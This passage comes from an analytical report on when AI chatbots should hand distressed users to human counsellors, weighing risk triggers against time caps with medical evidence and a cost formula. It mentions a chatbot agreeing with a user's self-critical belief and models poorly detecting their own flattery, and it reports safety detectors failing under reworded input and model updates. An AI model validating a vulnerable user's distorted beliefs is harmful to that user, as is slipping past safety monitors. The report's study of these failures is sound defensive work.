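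These comparisons have a serious weakness, because patients who stay in hospital longer are more likely to be there when residents change. If residents change every 28 days, a patient has about a 7 percent chance of being there for a change during a 2-day stay and a 36 percent chance during a 10-day stay. Patients who stay longer are also usually sicker, so more of them would die even if every handoff were perfect. In the study, patients whose intern changed had stayed for a median of five days, compared with two for the others. The researchers adjusted for length of stay, but it is only a rough measure of how ill someone is.

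Denson and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, between patients admitted in the two days before a change and patients admitted on the same two days a fortnight later. The difference in deaths disappeared. This comparison included fewer patients and could have missed a small effect, but it is much fairer. Another study of residents' changes, *Analysis of Resident and Attending Physician End-of-Rotation Changeover Days*, covered more than 95,000 patients over nine years. Stays were longer by 0.13 to 0.20 days, with no increase in deaths or transfers to critical care in the following week.

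*Assessment of Care Handoffs Among Hospitalist Physicians and 30-Day Mortality* (Farid, Tsugawa and Jena, 2021) uses admission dates to compare similar patients who were more or less likely to change doctors. Hospitalists, who are fully trained doctors specialising in hospital care, usually work several days in a row and then hand over their patients. Someone admitted a day before the end of a hospitalist's run of shifts is likely to change doctors, while a similar patient admitted a week earlier often isn't. The date of admission has little to do with how ill the patient is.

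Across 597,288 hospital stays, 10.6 percent of patients died within 30 days of discharge, both among those likely to change doctors and among the others. But among the sickest quarter, the figure was 27.8 percent for those likely to change doctors and 26.8 percent for the others. That one-point difference (95 percent confidence interval 0.5 to 1.4) may understate the effect of a handoff, because some patients in the first group kept their doctor and some in the second changed doctors. Farid and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory, so it needs confirming.

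If the result holds up, careless handoffs may do more harm under a risk-based trigger than under a time cap. A cap hands over anyone who has talked for long enough, most of whom are probably in no danger, while a good trigger picks out the users in the most danger, whom a careless handoff may hurt most. Those users may also gain the most from talking to a person, so companies should improve these handoffs rather than avoid them.

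### Handovers during surgery

Two studies of anaesthesia show how much a study's method can affect its result. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, reviewed 14 studies of operations in which one anaesthetist replaced another. The largest followed 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario. In 5,941 of these operations, the first anaesthetist left before the end and did not return.

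The only randomised trial in the review was HandiCAP, in Germany. It assigned 1,817 patients to a complete handover or none, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials. Both studies counted how many patients died, returned to hospital or had a serious complication within 30 days.

| | Ontario | HandiCAP |
|---|---|---|
| How patients came to have a handover | In the course of ordinary work | By random assignment |
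| Death, readmission or serious complication, with a handover | 35.9% (adjusted) | 268 of 891 patients |
| The same, without a handover | 29.1% (adjusted) | 284 of 881 patients |
| Estimated effect of a handover | 6.8 points worse | 2.5 points better |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 4.5 to 9.1 points worse | 6.8 points better to 1.9 points worse |

Taken at face value, the Ontario figures mean one more bad outcome for every 15 handovers. HandiCAP found no significant difference, and its confidence interval excludes an increase as large as Ontario's.

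The most likely explanation is that the Ontario operations with handovers were harder to begin with. They lasted a median of 275 minutes, compared with 180 for the others, and 42 percent were urgent, compared with 27 percent. Before any adjustment, the gap in bad outcomes was 14 percentage points. Adjusting for the operation's length and urgency and the patient's recorded illnesses halved the gap. Some of the rest could be due to how badly an operation was going when the first anaesthetist left, which the hospital records didn't show.

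The handovers may also have differed. HandiCAP left out operations at night and at weekends, when staff are more likely to be tired. In German hospitals a senior anaesthetist supervises three or four operating rooms at once, and may already have known the patient when the new anaesthetist arrived. The HandiCAP researchers also told staff what information to pass on, though not how to do it, so routine handovers in the trial may have been better than usual.

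HandiCAP is better evidence on whether a planned daytime handover is itself dangerous, but it doesn't show that a rushed handover at 3 a.m. is safe.

Zou and colleagues combined the studies and found that handovers were associated with a 44 percent higher risk of death or complications. This figure is less reliable than it looks. The other 13 studies were all retrospective, and if most of them share the same bias, pooling them makes the biased estimate more precise but not more accurate. The results also varied far more from study to study than chance would explain, so a single average is a poor guide to any particular kind of handover.

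A company planning a cap can arrange handovers like those in HandiCAP, because it knows in advance when each conversation will end. Triggers will more often cause handovers at short notice and late at night. All these studies also concern one trained professional replacing another in the same building, and a chatbot and a crisis counsellor have much less in common than two such professionals.

### Whether better handoffs reduce harm

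The best-known attempt to improve handoffs in hospitals is I-PASS, whose letters stand for the parts of a good one:

- **I**llness severity: how urgent the case is.
- **P**atient summary: what has happened and what the current plan is.
- **A**ction list: what remains to be done.
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
- **S**ynthesis by receiver: the person taking over repeats the main points, so that the other can correct mistakes.

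Starmer and colleagues tested I-PASS at nine programmes that train children's doctors in the United States and Canada. They recorded errors for six months, spent six months introducing the method, and then recorded errors for another six months, at the same time of year as the first period. The two recording periods covered 10,740 admissions.

Medical errors fell by 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell by 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3. Harm that doctors couldn't have prevented hardly changed, as one would expect if better communication caused the improvement. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

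The study had no control group, so something else in the hospitals could have improved over the same year. Error rates fell significantly at only six of the nine sites, although handoffs improved at all nine. The nurses who collected the reports knew which period it was. The doctors who classified the errors didn't, but they relied on what the nurses had found.

Changes in how people recorded or sorted errors may also have exaggerated the benefit. Errors in taking a history or examining a patient fell from 43 to none, which is hard to attribute to better handoffs alone. These errors and those classed as "other and multifactorial" accounted for nearly half of the fall in the total count. Diagnostic errors, which a clearer handoff could plausibly prevent, also fell, from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions. Medication errors did not change significantly.

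*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) describes a later introduction of the method at 32 hospitals, including wards for adults. Before training, doctors regularly covered all five parts in 20 percent of the spoken sessions observed and 10 percent of the written ones. Afterwards, they did so in 66 and 74 percent. Harm that residents blamed on bad handoffs fell by 47 percent. But the residents reporting the harm had been taught that I-PASS would reduce it, and again there was no control group. Several of the researchers also own shares in a company that sells I-PASS training, though independent statisticians analysed the data.

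Randomised trials have been less encouraging. In one, described in PSNet's *Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness*, intensive care staff felt better prepared for their shifts after the training, but patients did not leave sooner or spend less time on ventilators. *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018) reports that a structured handoff made little difference to most measures of how the ward worked, and that resource use went up. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) describes a programme that kept its written handoffs at a higher standard for 18 months without a significant change in readmissions.

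Time on a ventilator and readmission depend on many things besides one conversation between doctors, so these studies could have missed a real benefit. Still, the evidence that structured handoffs convey more information is much stronger than the evidence that they prevent harm. For an AI company, the extra information is probably reason enough to try them, since software can fill in most of a form at almost no cost.

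A form is only part of I-PASS, however. The hospitals also ran a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and senior doctors watched handoffs and gave feedback. The studies tested the whole package, so they can't show how much the form would achieve alone.

### When a machine hands over to a person

Automated cars have to hand over within seconds. A driver who has been reading emails can usually grab the wheel quickly when an alarm sounds, but may need longer to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, allows for this delay by requiring the car to keep driving after it requests a takeover. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

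A chatbot that shows a phone number and ends the conversation is more like a car that sounds the alarm and stops steering at the same moment. It would be safer to keep the conversation going until a person has joined and accepted the case. The chatbot can do less in the meantime, for instance by no longer discussing a user's delusion but still answering questions about the wait.

That wait may be long, because queues grow quickly when staff are almost always busy. Suppose ten counsellors each spend 20 minutes on a conversation, and 24 users an hour ask for one. The counsellors are busy 80 percent of the time. If requests arrive at random and nobody gives up, the standard formula for queues gives an average wait of about 4 minutes. If a new trigger raises requests by just under a fifth, the counsellors are busy 95 percent of the time and the average wait is 33 minutes.

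In practice, many people will leave before a counsellor answers. If a trigger fires in 1,000 conversations in a month, 600 users might accept the offer of a counsellor and 450 might still be there when one answers. The company may report 1,000 handoffs, although only 450 users spoke to anyone. The other 550 still have the chatbot if it kept talking to them, but if it stopped when the trigger fired, they have neither a counsellor nor the chatbot.

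A company can measure most of this from its own logs. It should count how many users accept a handoff, how long they wait, how many leave and at what point. It should also ask counsellors which facts they had to find out again, because a handoff has failed in an important way if a frightened person has to start from the beginning. The company could use the same figures to measure the harm a cap does, if it also checks how many users were in the middle of asking for help when they reached it.

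In the Alibaba experiment, human help worked much less well once the customer's mood had worsened. That is a reason to offer human help early, although an early offer will also reach more users who don't need it and lengthen the queue for those who do.

Handoffs also vary in how much information they include. OpenAI's Trusted Contact message includes no transcript, so the friend or relative who gets it can't tell what happened or what the user has already tried. A friend can start by asking how the user is, but a crisis counsellor who has never met the user needs more information. AHRQ's *Tool*, a guide to I-PASS, suggests that a standard format may be particularly important in virtual care, where the staff never meet.

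### A note for a crisis counsellor

Maya, an invented user, is 24 and lives alone. She has been talking to a chatbot since 22:00 about losing her job. At 02:40 she writes that she has thought about taking an overdose. A trigger fires, and she agrees to talk to a counsellor. The conversation is now 140 turns long.

At an average of 150 words a turn, the transcript is 21,000 words long. A counsellor reading 240 words a minute would need almost an hour and a half to read it, while an I-PASS note takes about a minute. The table shows what the note might contain and what would be missing without it.

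| Part | The note | With only a transcript | If the chatbot just stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Urgent. Suicidal thoughts tonight, with medicine in the flat. At 03:05 she said she had taken nothing. | The counsellor has to search for the danger and may greet her as a routine case | Nobody knows that she is in danger |
| Patient summary | Lost her job on Monday. About three hours' sleep in two nights. Has told nobody else. Her sister Leila is close to her. | The facts are there, but hours apart | Maya has to explain everything again, if she contacts anyone |
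| Action list | Counsellor: ask again whether she has taken anything, and help her put the medicine out of reach. Chatbot: stay until the counsellor joins. | It shows what the chatbot suggested, but not who should do what next | Her half-made plan to move the medicine is forgotten |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If she has taken something or stops replying, call emergency services. She has named her city but not her address, so ask for it early. | No plan exists, and the missing address is easy to overlook | No one can send help |
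| Synthesis by receiver | The counsellor repeats the main points to Maya, corrects any mistakes and accepts the case at 03:12. | The company can't tell whether anyone has read it | There is no receiver |

The counsellor should still have the transcript and be able to jump from each line of the note to the messages behind it, which makes it easier to check the note instead of relying on it. The note should also separate what Maya said from what the software inferred. "She said at 03:05 that she had taken nothing" is safer than "no overdose" because the counsellor can see how old the information is and where it came from.

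The summary should also say that when Maya wrote at about one in the morning that her friends were tired of her, the chatbot agreed. The counsellor needs to know this because Maya may now see the chatbot's reply as neutral confirmation. A chatbot writing its own summary might well leave this out or record the friends' impatience as a fact. A separate model should therefore write the summary and look specifically for bad advice.

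In a hospital, the departing doctor listens to the incoming doctor's summary and corrects it. Here Maya is a better judge of the counsellor's summary than the chatbot is. When the counsellor says, "I understand your sister is nearby," Maya can reply that Leila moved abroad last year, which the chatbot had missed. The counsellor then knows not to count on Leila coming round tonight.

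## How accurate a trigger must be to beat a fixed cap

A counsellor may save Maya's life, but most of the people a trigger interrupts will not be in danger. Harmful conversations are rare, so even a low false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. A fixed cap also interrupts mostly people who are not in danger, so a company choosing between the two has to weigh the harm each one prevents against the trouble it causes.

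### The formula

Suppose a share *p* of conversations is harmful, meaning the user will come to harm unless someone steps in. A timely handoff to a person prevents an amount of harm *B*. Every handoff also does an amount of harm *H*, whether or not the user needed it, because it takes staff time, makes the user wait and can lose information.

The trigger hands over a share *s* of the harmful conversations in time (its sensitivity) and a share *f* of the harmless ones (its false alarm rate). The cap interrupts a share *c* of the harmful conversations in time and a share *q* of the harmless ones. Each harmful conversation handed over gains *B* − *H*, and each harmless one loses *H*. The average value per conversation is therefore:

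trigger = *p* × *s* × (*B* − *H*) − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *H*

cap = *p* × *c* × (*B* − *H*) − (1 − *p*) × *q* × *H*

Subtracting one from the other, the trigger is better when:

*p*(*s* − *c*)(*B* − *H*) > (1 − *p*)(*f* − *q*)*H*

The left side is the extra benefit from the harmful conversations that only the trigger catches. The right side is the extra harm from its false alarms. A trigger that catches more of the harmful conversations and interrupts fewer of the harmless ones is better than the cap for any values of *p*, *B* and *H*, provided a handoff does more good than harm.

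### A million conversations

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. One conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a timely handoff averts 100 times as much harm as it causes (*B* = 100*H*). The cap interrupts 60 percent of harmful conversations in time and 5 percent of harmless ones. The trigger catches 70 percent of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones.

| | Cap | Trigger |
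|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations handed over, out of 1,000 | 600 | 700 |
| Harmless conversations handed over, out of 999,000 | 49,950 | 9,990 |
| Gain from the harmful ones, at 99H each | 59,400H | 69,300H |
| Cost of the harmless ones, at H each | 49,950H | 9,990H |
| Net value | 9,450H | 59,310H |

The trigger is worth about six times as much as the cap, and four-fifths of its advantage comes from interrupting fewer harmless conversations. If its false alarm rate stayed the same, it would therefore match the cap even if it caught only about 20 percent of harmful conversations. If it still caught 70 percent, its false alarm rate could rise to about 6 percent before the cap did better.

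A handoff is worth making when the chance that the conversation is harmful exceeds *H*/*B*, which is 1 percent in this example. Harmful conversations make up 6.5 percent of the trigger's handoffs but only 1.2 percent of the cap's, so the cap is barely worth using. If *B* were less than about 84 times *H*, the cap would be worse than doing nothing.

The cap can be worth more than the trigger if people value preventing harm much more highly. If *B* is 1,000*H* and the trigger catches only half of the harmful conversations, the cap is worth about 549,000*H* and the trigger about 490,000*H*. Someone who thinks a missed suicide is thousands of times worse than an unnecessary handoff should choose whichever method misses fewer people, almost regardless of false alarms.

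The formula also assumes that the cap hands users to a person. A cap that only ends the chat costs less but probably helps less too. If it averted half as much harm at a fifth of the cost, it would be worth about 20,000*H*, a third of the trigger's value. And if stopping is good for the user, as it may be for a 14-year-old at midnight, interrupting even a harmless conversation is a benefit.

### How common danger is

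In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). The first group was therefore about 1.2 million people and the second about 560,000, with some people in both.

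These are shares of users, while *p* is a share of conversations. Someone who mentions suicide in one of 20 conversations that week counts fully in OpenAI's figure. Many people who give an explicit sign may also get a good reply and need no handoff. On the other hand, some people come to harm without giving an explicit sign. The 0.1 percent in the example is therefore only a plausible order of magnitude.

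The share also depends on the product. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 sessions and found suicidal or self-harm content in six, or 1 percent. With the other inputs unchanged, the results for a million conversations would be:

| Harmful share | Value of the cap | Value of the trigger | Sensitivity at which the trigger matches the cap |
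|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −44,055H | −3,069H | Any, but both are worse than nothing |
| 0.1% | 9,450H | 59,310H | 20% |
| 1% | 544,500H | 683,100H | 56% |

When danger is very rare, as it might be for a coding assistant, whether a trigger beats a fixed cap depends on how often it raises false alarms. On a mental-health app, missed cases matter much more, and a trigger that catches only a third of dangerous cases would do worse than the cap.

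### How accurate published detectors are

In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), Nelson, Wong and colleagues tested a crisis filter made by their employer, Verily. On Verily's own set of 1,800 simulated messages, the filter caught 99 percent of crises with a false alarm rate of 0.8 percent. On 794 messages from a public NVIDIA dataset, it caught almost as large a share, but the false alarm rate rose to 14.1 percent. The harmless messages in Verily's set were about topics such as appointments, insurance and diet, which are easy to tell apart from a crisis.

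In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a system on whole simulated conversations. The system, developed at the company Sword Health, uses a small classifier to flag possible danger and a reasoning model to check each flag. It caught 92 percent of the unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged 15 percent of the safe ones. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that a system for screening Reddit posts missed 10 percent of those from a suicide forum and flagged about 23 percent of those labelled safe. Many of the "safe" posts came from forums on depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder, so some of those flags may have been correct.

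This table puts the published rates into the example, with one harmful conversation in 1,000 and *B* = 100*H*. The cap's value was 9,450*H*.

| Detector and test | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Value per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter, on Verily's messages | 99% | 0.8% | 90,000H |
| Verily's filter, on NVIDIA's messages | 98% | 14.1% | −44,000H |
| OpenAI's moderation tool, on Verily's messages | 42% | 0.1% | 40,000H |
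| OpenAI's moderation tool, on NVIDIA's messages | 88% | 10.1% | −14,000H |
| Sword Health's system, on simulated conversations | 92% | 15% | −59,000H |
| Reddit screening | 90% | 23% | −141,000H |

The negative values are too pessimistic for a general chatbot. Most of its harmless conversations are about topics like recipes or spreadsheets, which are much less likely to set off an alarm than posts from a depression forum. The table also counts every alarm as a full handoff, whereas Sword Health's system only changes how the chatbot replies. Still, the same two detectors go from clearly beating the cap to doing more harm than good when the messages change, so a company can't rely on accuracy figures from someone else's test.

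Sensitivity in the formula counts only harmful conversations caught in time. Of the 264 unsafe conversations in the test by Areias and colleagues, the system flagged 57 percent no later than the psychologists did and another 14 percent one turn later. It flagged 21 percent two or more turns late and missed 8 percent. If one turn late is acceptable, its timely sensitivity was about 71 percent, compared with 92 percent when all late flags count. But when more than one psychologist judged a conversation unsafe, they chose the same turn only 61 percent of the time.

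The evidence from real conversations is more encouraging but limited. In the random sample from Ash, a language model judge caught all six cases the clinicians had found and raised five false alarms among the other 594 sessions. With only six cases, its true sensitivity could be from 54 to 100 percent. The judge read finished sessions, so this result doesn't show how early a live trigger would have acted.

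Ash's live classifier did less well. The judge flagged 800 of 20,000 sessions for review, and the classifier had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk of suicide or self-harm in 80. Even if all 456 were real, the classifier caught at most 85 percent of the real cases. Ash itself still gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 sessions its classifier missed. Stamatis and colleagues include employees of the company that makes Ash.

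### Accuracy can change without warning

A detector that passes its tests can fail later because users phrase things differently. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* reports that, with the threshold set to catch 90 percent of harmful sessions, its neural network's false alarm rate rose from 0.8 to 42.5 percent after a language model reworded the test conversations. A sturdier version had a rate of 17.5 percent on the reworded set. When the researchers trained the network on two types of attack and tested it on a third, it usually ranked harmful sessions below harmless ones.

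Replacing the chatbot's model can also change the false alarm rate of a detector that reads the model's internal activity. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set such detectors to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying models. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, reaching 15.12 percent in the worst case. In one comparison it fell by at least half, which made the detector more permissive than intended.

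At a false alarm rate of 15 percent, the trigger in the example would go from the best option to worse than doing nothing, even if it caught every harmful conversation. The usual check would not reveal the problem, because the detectors still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before. Shire and Kim fixed it simply by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold, which returned the false alarm rate to its target in all nine cases of the first part of their study.

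### How many people would have to read the alarms

The trigger in the example produces 10,690 alarms per million conversations. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, that is about 1,800 hours of work, or about 300 shifts with six hours of reading in each. The cap would send over 50,000 conversations to people and require about 1,400 shifts.

Suppose a company screens 800 million users once a week, and 0.15 percent of them show signs of suicidal planning. With the best accuracy Verily reported, the filter would raise about 7.6 million alarms a week, of which 16 percent would be real. If each reviewer read for 30 hours a week, the company would need about 42,000 reviewers. With the false alarm rate from NVIDIA's messages, it would need more than 600,000.

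Even if the "small team" that reviews Trusted Contact cases for OpenAI had 100 people, it could read only about 18,000 cases a week, enough to cover 1.5 percent of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate. Many users have no trusted contact, which reduces the load, but the software must also discard most possible cases before a person sees them. How many people in the discarded cases needed help depends on a threshold that OpenAI hasn't published.

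Screening every message increases the load further. If each harmless message had an independent 0.8 percent chance of raising an alarm, at least one alarm would occur in 8 percent of 10-message conversations and 55 percent of 100-message conversations. Such a trigger would behave much like a cap on length. In practice the false alarms cluster, because someone writing a murder mystery sets off many more than someone planning a holiday. Even so, a company should measure false alarms per conversation, not per message.

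### What happens when most alarms are false

In the example, 93 percent of the trigger's alarms are false. Nurses in intensive care face a similar rate of false alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the monitors of 461 patients, and nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms. According to *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*, 88.8 percent were false. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* reports that the study's 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms of all kinds in a month, or about 1,000 per bed per day. Accuracy ranged from 3.3 percent for one type of slow heartbeat to 68.7 percent for ventricular fibrillation, which can kill within minutes.

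Staff stop responding to alarms like these. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86 to 99.5 percent of alarms were false and nurses ignored alarms or inappropriately switched them off. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* adds that alarm fatigue can delay responses and lead staff to reset alarms to unsafe ranges. It cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which attributed 237 deaths between 2002 and 2004 to neglected alarms.

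If reviewers of AI conversations acted properly on only 40 percent of real alarms, the trigger's effective sensitivity would fall from 70 to 28 percent, and its value from 59,310*H* to about 17,700*H*. That is still more than the cap's 9,450*H*, but the cap's value would fall too if its cases went to the same reviewers, because almost 99 percent of those cases would be false alarms.

Estimates of false alarms depend heavily on what counts as false. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which 70.8 percent of alarms were valid and another in which only 16.9 percent were properly triggered. A brief drop in oxygen is real, but it usually passes within seconds and needs no response. Similarly, a user may really have mentioned suicide, but while describing a film. In the formula, an alarm is worth raising only if a handoff would help.

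A second check on the trigger's alarms can reduce the burden on reviewers. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* describes an algorithm by Aboukhalil and colleagues that compared heart-rhythm alarms with the patient's blood pressure. It removed 59.7 percent of false alarms. It removed no real alarms except those of one type, of which it removed 9.4 percent. Even if a second check removed 9.4 percent of all the trigger's real alarms along with 59.7 percent of the false ones, the trigger's net value would barely change. Reviewers would have 56 percent fewer alarms to read and might take each one more seriously.

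### Whether a model can judge its own reliability

A company would need less outside screening if an assistant could recognise that its own replies were getting worse and ask for help. But tired people are poor judges of their own alertness, and a model would have to judge its replies using the same text that may have distorted them.

A model's self-reports are useful only if its confidence matches its results. About 90 percent of the replies it rates 90 percent likely to be safe should be safe. In late 2025, Anthropic tested a related ability by giving newer Claude models real conversations that older ones had sometimes handled badly and checking whether they would change course. In conversations involving mental-health struggles, suicide or self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the older Opus 4.1.

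In a similar test of flattery, Opus 4.5 changed course only 10 percent of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37 percent. Anthropic hadn't selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. Neither test had the models report their confidence, and a model may detect a problem without acting on it. But the contrast suggests that models detect an explicit crisis much more readily than their own excessive agreement, which is the failure that matters most in a delusional spiral.

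Shnaidman's experiment also points to weak self-assessment, because making a model check its own answer rarely undid the effect of a user's pressure.

A company can still hand off conversations when the assistant asks for help, as long as it never cancels a handoff because the assistant didn't ask. If the assistant asked for help in 30 of the 300 harmful conversations the trigger missed, the extra handoffs would be worthwhile provided it also asked in fewer than about 0.3 percent of harmless conversations.

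A separate model reading the transcript should do better because it has no earlier replies of its own to stay consistent with, but its judgement would still be imperfect. When Moore and colleagues used a language model to label the chat logs of people who reported harm, its agreement with human readers was 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human readers agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.61.

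### Adding a cap behind the trigger

A cap might catch some of the 300 harmful conversations that the trigger misses. If it interrupts 60 percent of them, the same share as for harmful conversations in general, it catches 180 and gains 17,820*H*. But it also interrupts about 49,450 harmless conversations that the trigger left alone, so adding the cap lowers the total value by about 31,600*H*. Even if the cap caught all 300, adding it would still lower the total value.

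The cap looks better as insurance against a broken trigger, because it would still provide its original 9,450*H* if the trigger stopped working completely. But the trigger would have to be broken about 77 percent of the time for that benefit to make up for the cap's losses while the trigger works. A company whose trigger fails that often should replace the trigger.

A much looser cap gives better protection relative to the number of harmless conversations it interrupts. Suppose, again for illustration, that a limit of several hours a day interrupts 20 percent of harmful conversations and 0.1 percent of harmless ones.

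| Change in value from adding a cap | Trigger working | Trigger broken |
|---|---|---|
| Tight cap (60% of harmful, 5% of harmless) | −31,600H | +9,450H |
| Loose cap (20% of harmful, 0.1% of harmless) | +4,950H | +18,800H |

The loose cap adds value whether the trigger works or is broken, because the conversations it stops are much more likely to be harmful than those the tight cap stops. With the example's other inputs, a cap behind a working trigger is worthwhile only if it is at least 33 times as likely to stop a harmful conversation that the trigger missed as a harmless one. If the trigger is broken, about 10 times is enough. The loose cap's ratio is 200, while the tight cap's is 12, so the tight cap is worthwhile only if the trigger is broken.

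Even a loose daily cap would probably have interrupted Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, though it wouldn't help someone who has a crisis in the third message. The calculation also assumes that the trigger's misses are spread evenly over short and long conversations, which may not be true. One Ash user invented a code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm, and the classifier didn't recognise it when the user later wrote only in code. If triggers mostly miss people who talk indirectly for hours, a cap is more useful than the table indicates.

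A cap does not help when a trigger fails by raising too many alarms, as most of Shire and Kim's failing detectors did. The company needs to monitor the daily number of alarms and reset the threshold when that number jumps.

### Who has the missing numbers

AI companies could calculate several of the inputs from their own records, but outsiders can't.

| Input | What would measure it | Who has the data |
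|---|---|---|
| Harmful share (*p*) | Clinicians' review of a random sample of conversations | AI companies |
| Sensitivity (*s*) | The same review, including conversations that raised no alarm | AI companies |
| False alarm rate (*f*) | Reviewers' decisions on past alarms | AI companies |
| Harmless conversations a cap would stop (*q*) | The lengths of ordinary conversations | AI companies |
| Harmful conversations a cap would stop in time (*c*) | When danger first appeared in conversations that ended badly | AI companies, together with users and families |
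| Cost of a handoff (*H*) | Staff time, waiting times and users who give up | Support teams and crisis lines |
| Harm averted (*B*) | What happened to users afterwards | Nobody has it all |

*q* is the easiest to find because a company can count how many of last month's conversations exceeded one hour. It doesn't need to run an experiment or judge anyone's state of mind.

Sensitivity is much harder to measure, because missed cases are hidden among ordinary conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, clinicians would have to read about 100,000 random ones to find 100 harmful cases. At ten minutes each, that would take almost 17,000 hours. Companies can save time as Stamatis and colleagues did, by using a sensitive but imprecise model to select most of the conversations for review and checking a smaller random sample for cases it missed.

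Companies publish little data on how well their triggers work. Anthropic describes a classifier that shows users a crisis banner but gives no accuracy figures for it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US child-protection clearing house and 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, but no count of self-harm alerts.

European law requires more. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company must report on its automated moderation tools and human moderators, with the figures in separate files. Those rules mainly cover illegal content and breaches of a company's terms, so an alert that only asks a friend to check in may fall outside them.

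The harm a handoff prevents is the hardest input to measure, because a company usually doesn't know what happens to users after they close the app. To estimate it, researchers could offer earlier handoffs to a random half of the users whose risk scores fall just below the threshold and, with the users' consent, compare the two groups' later contacts with crisis lines and hospitals.
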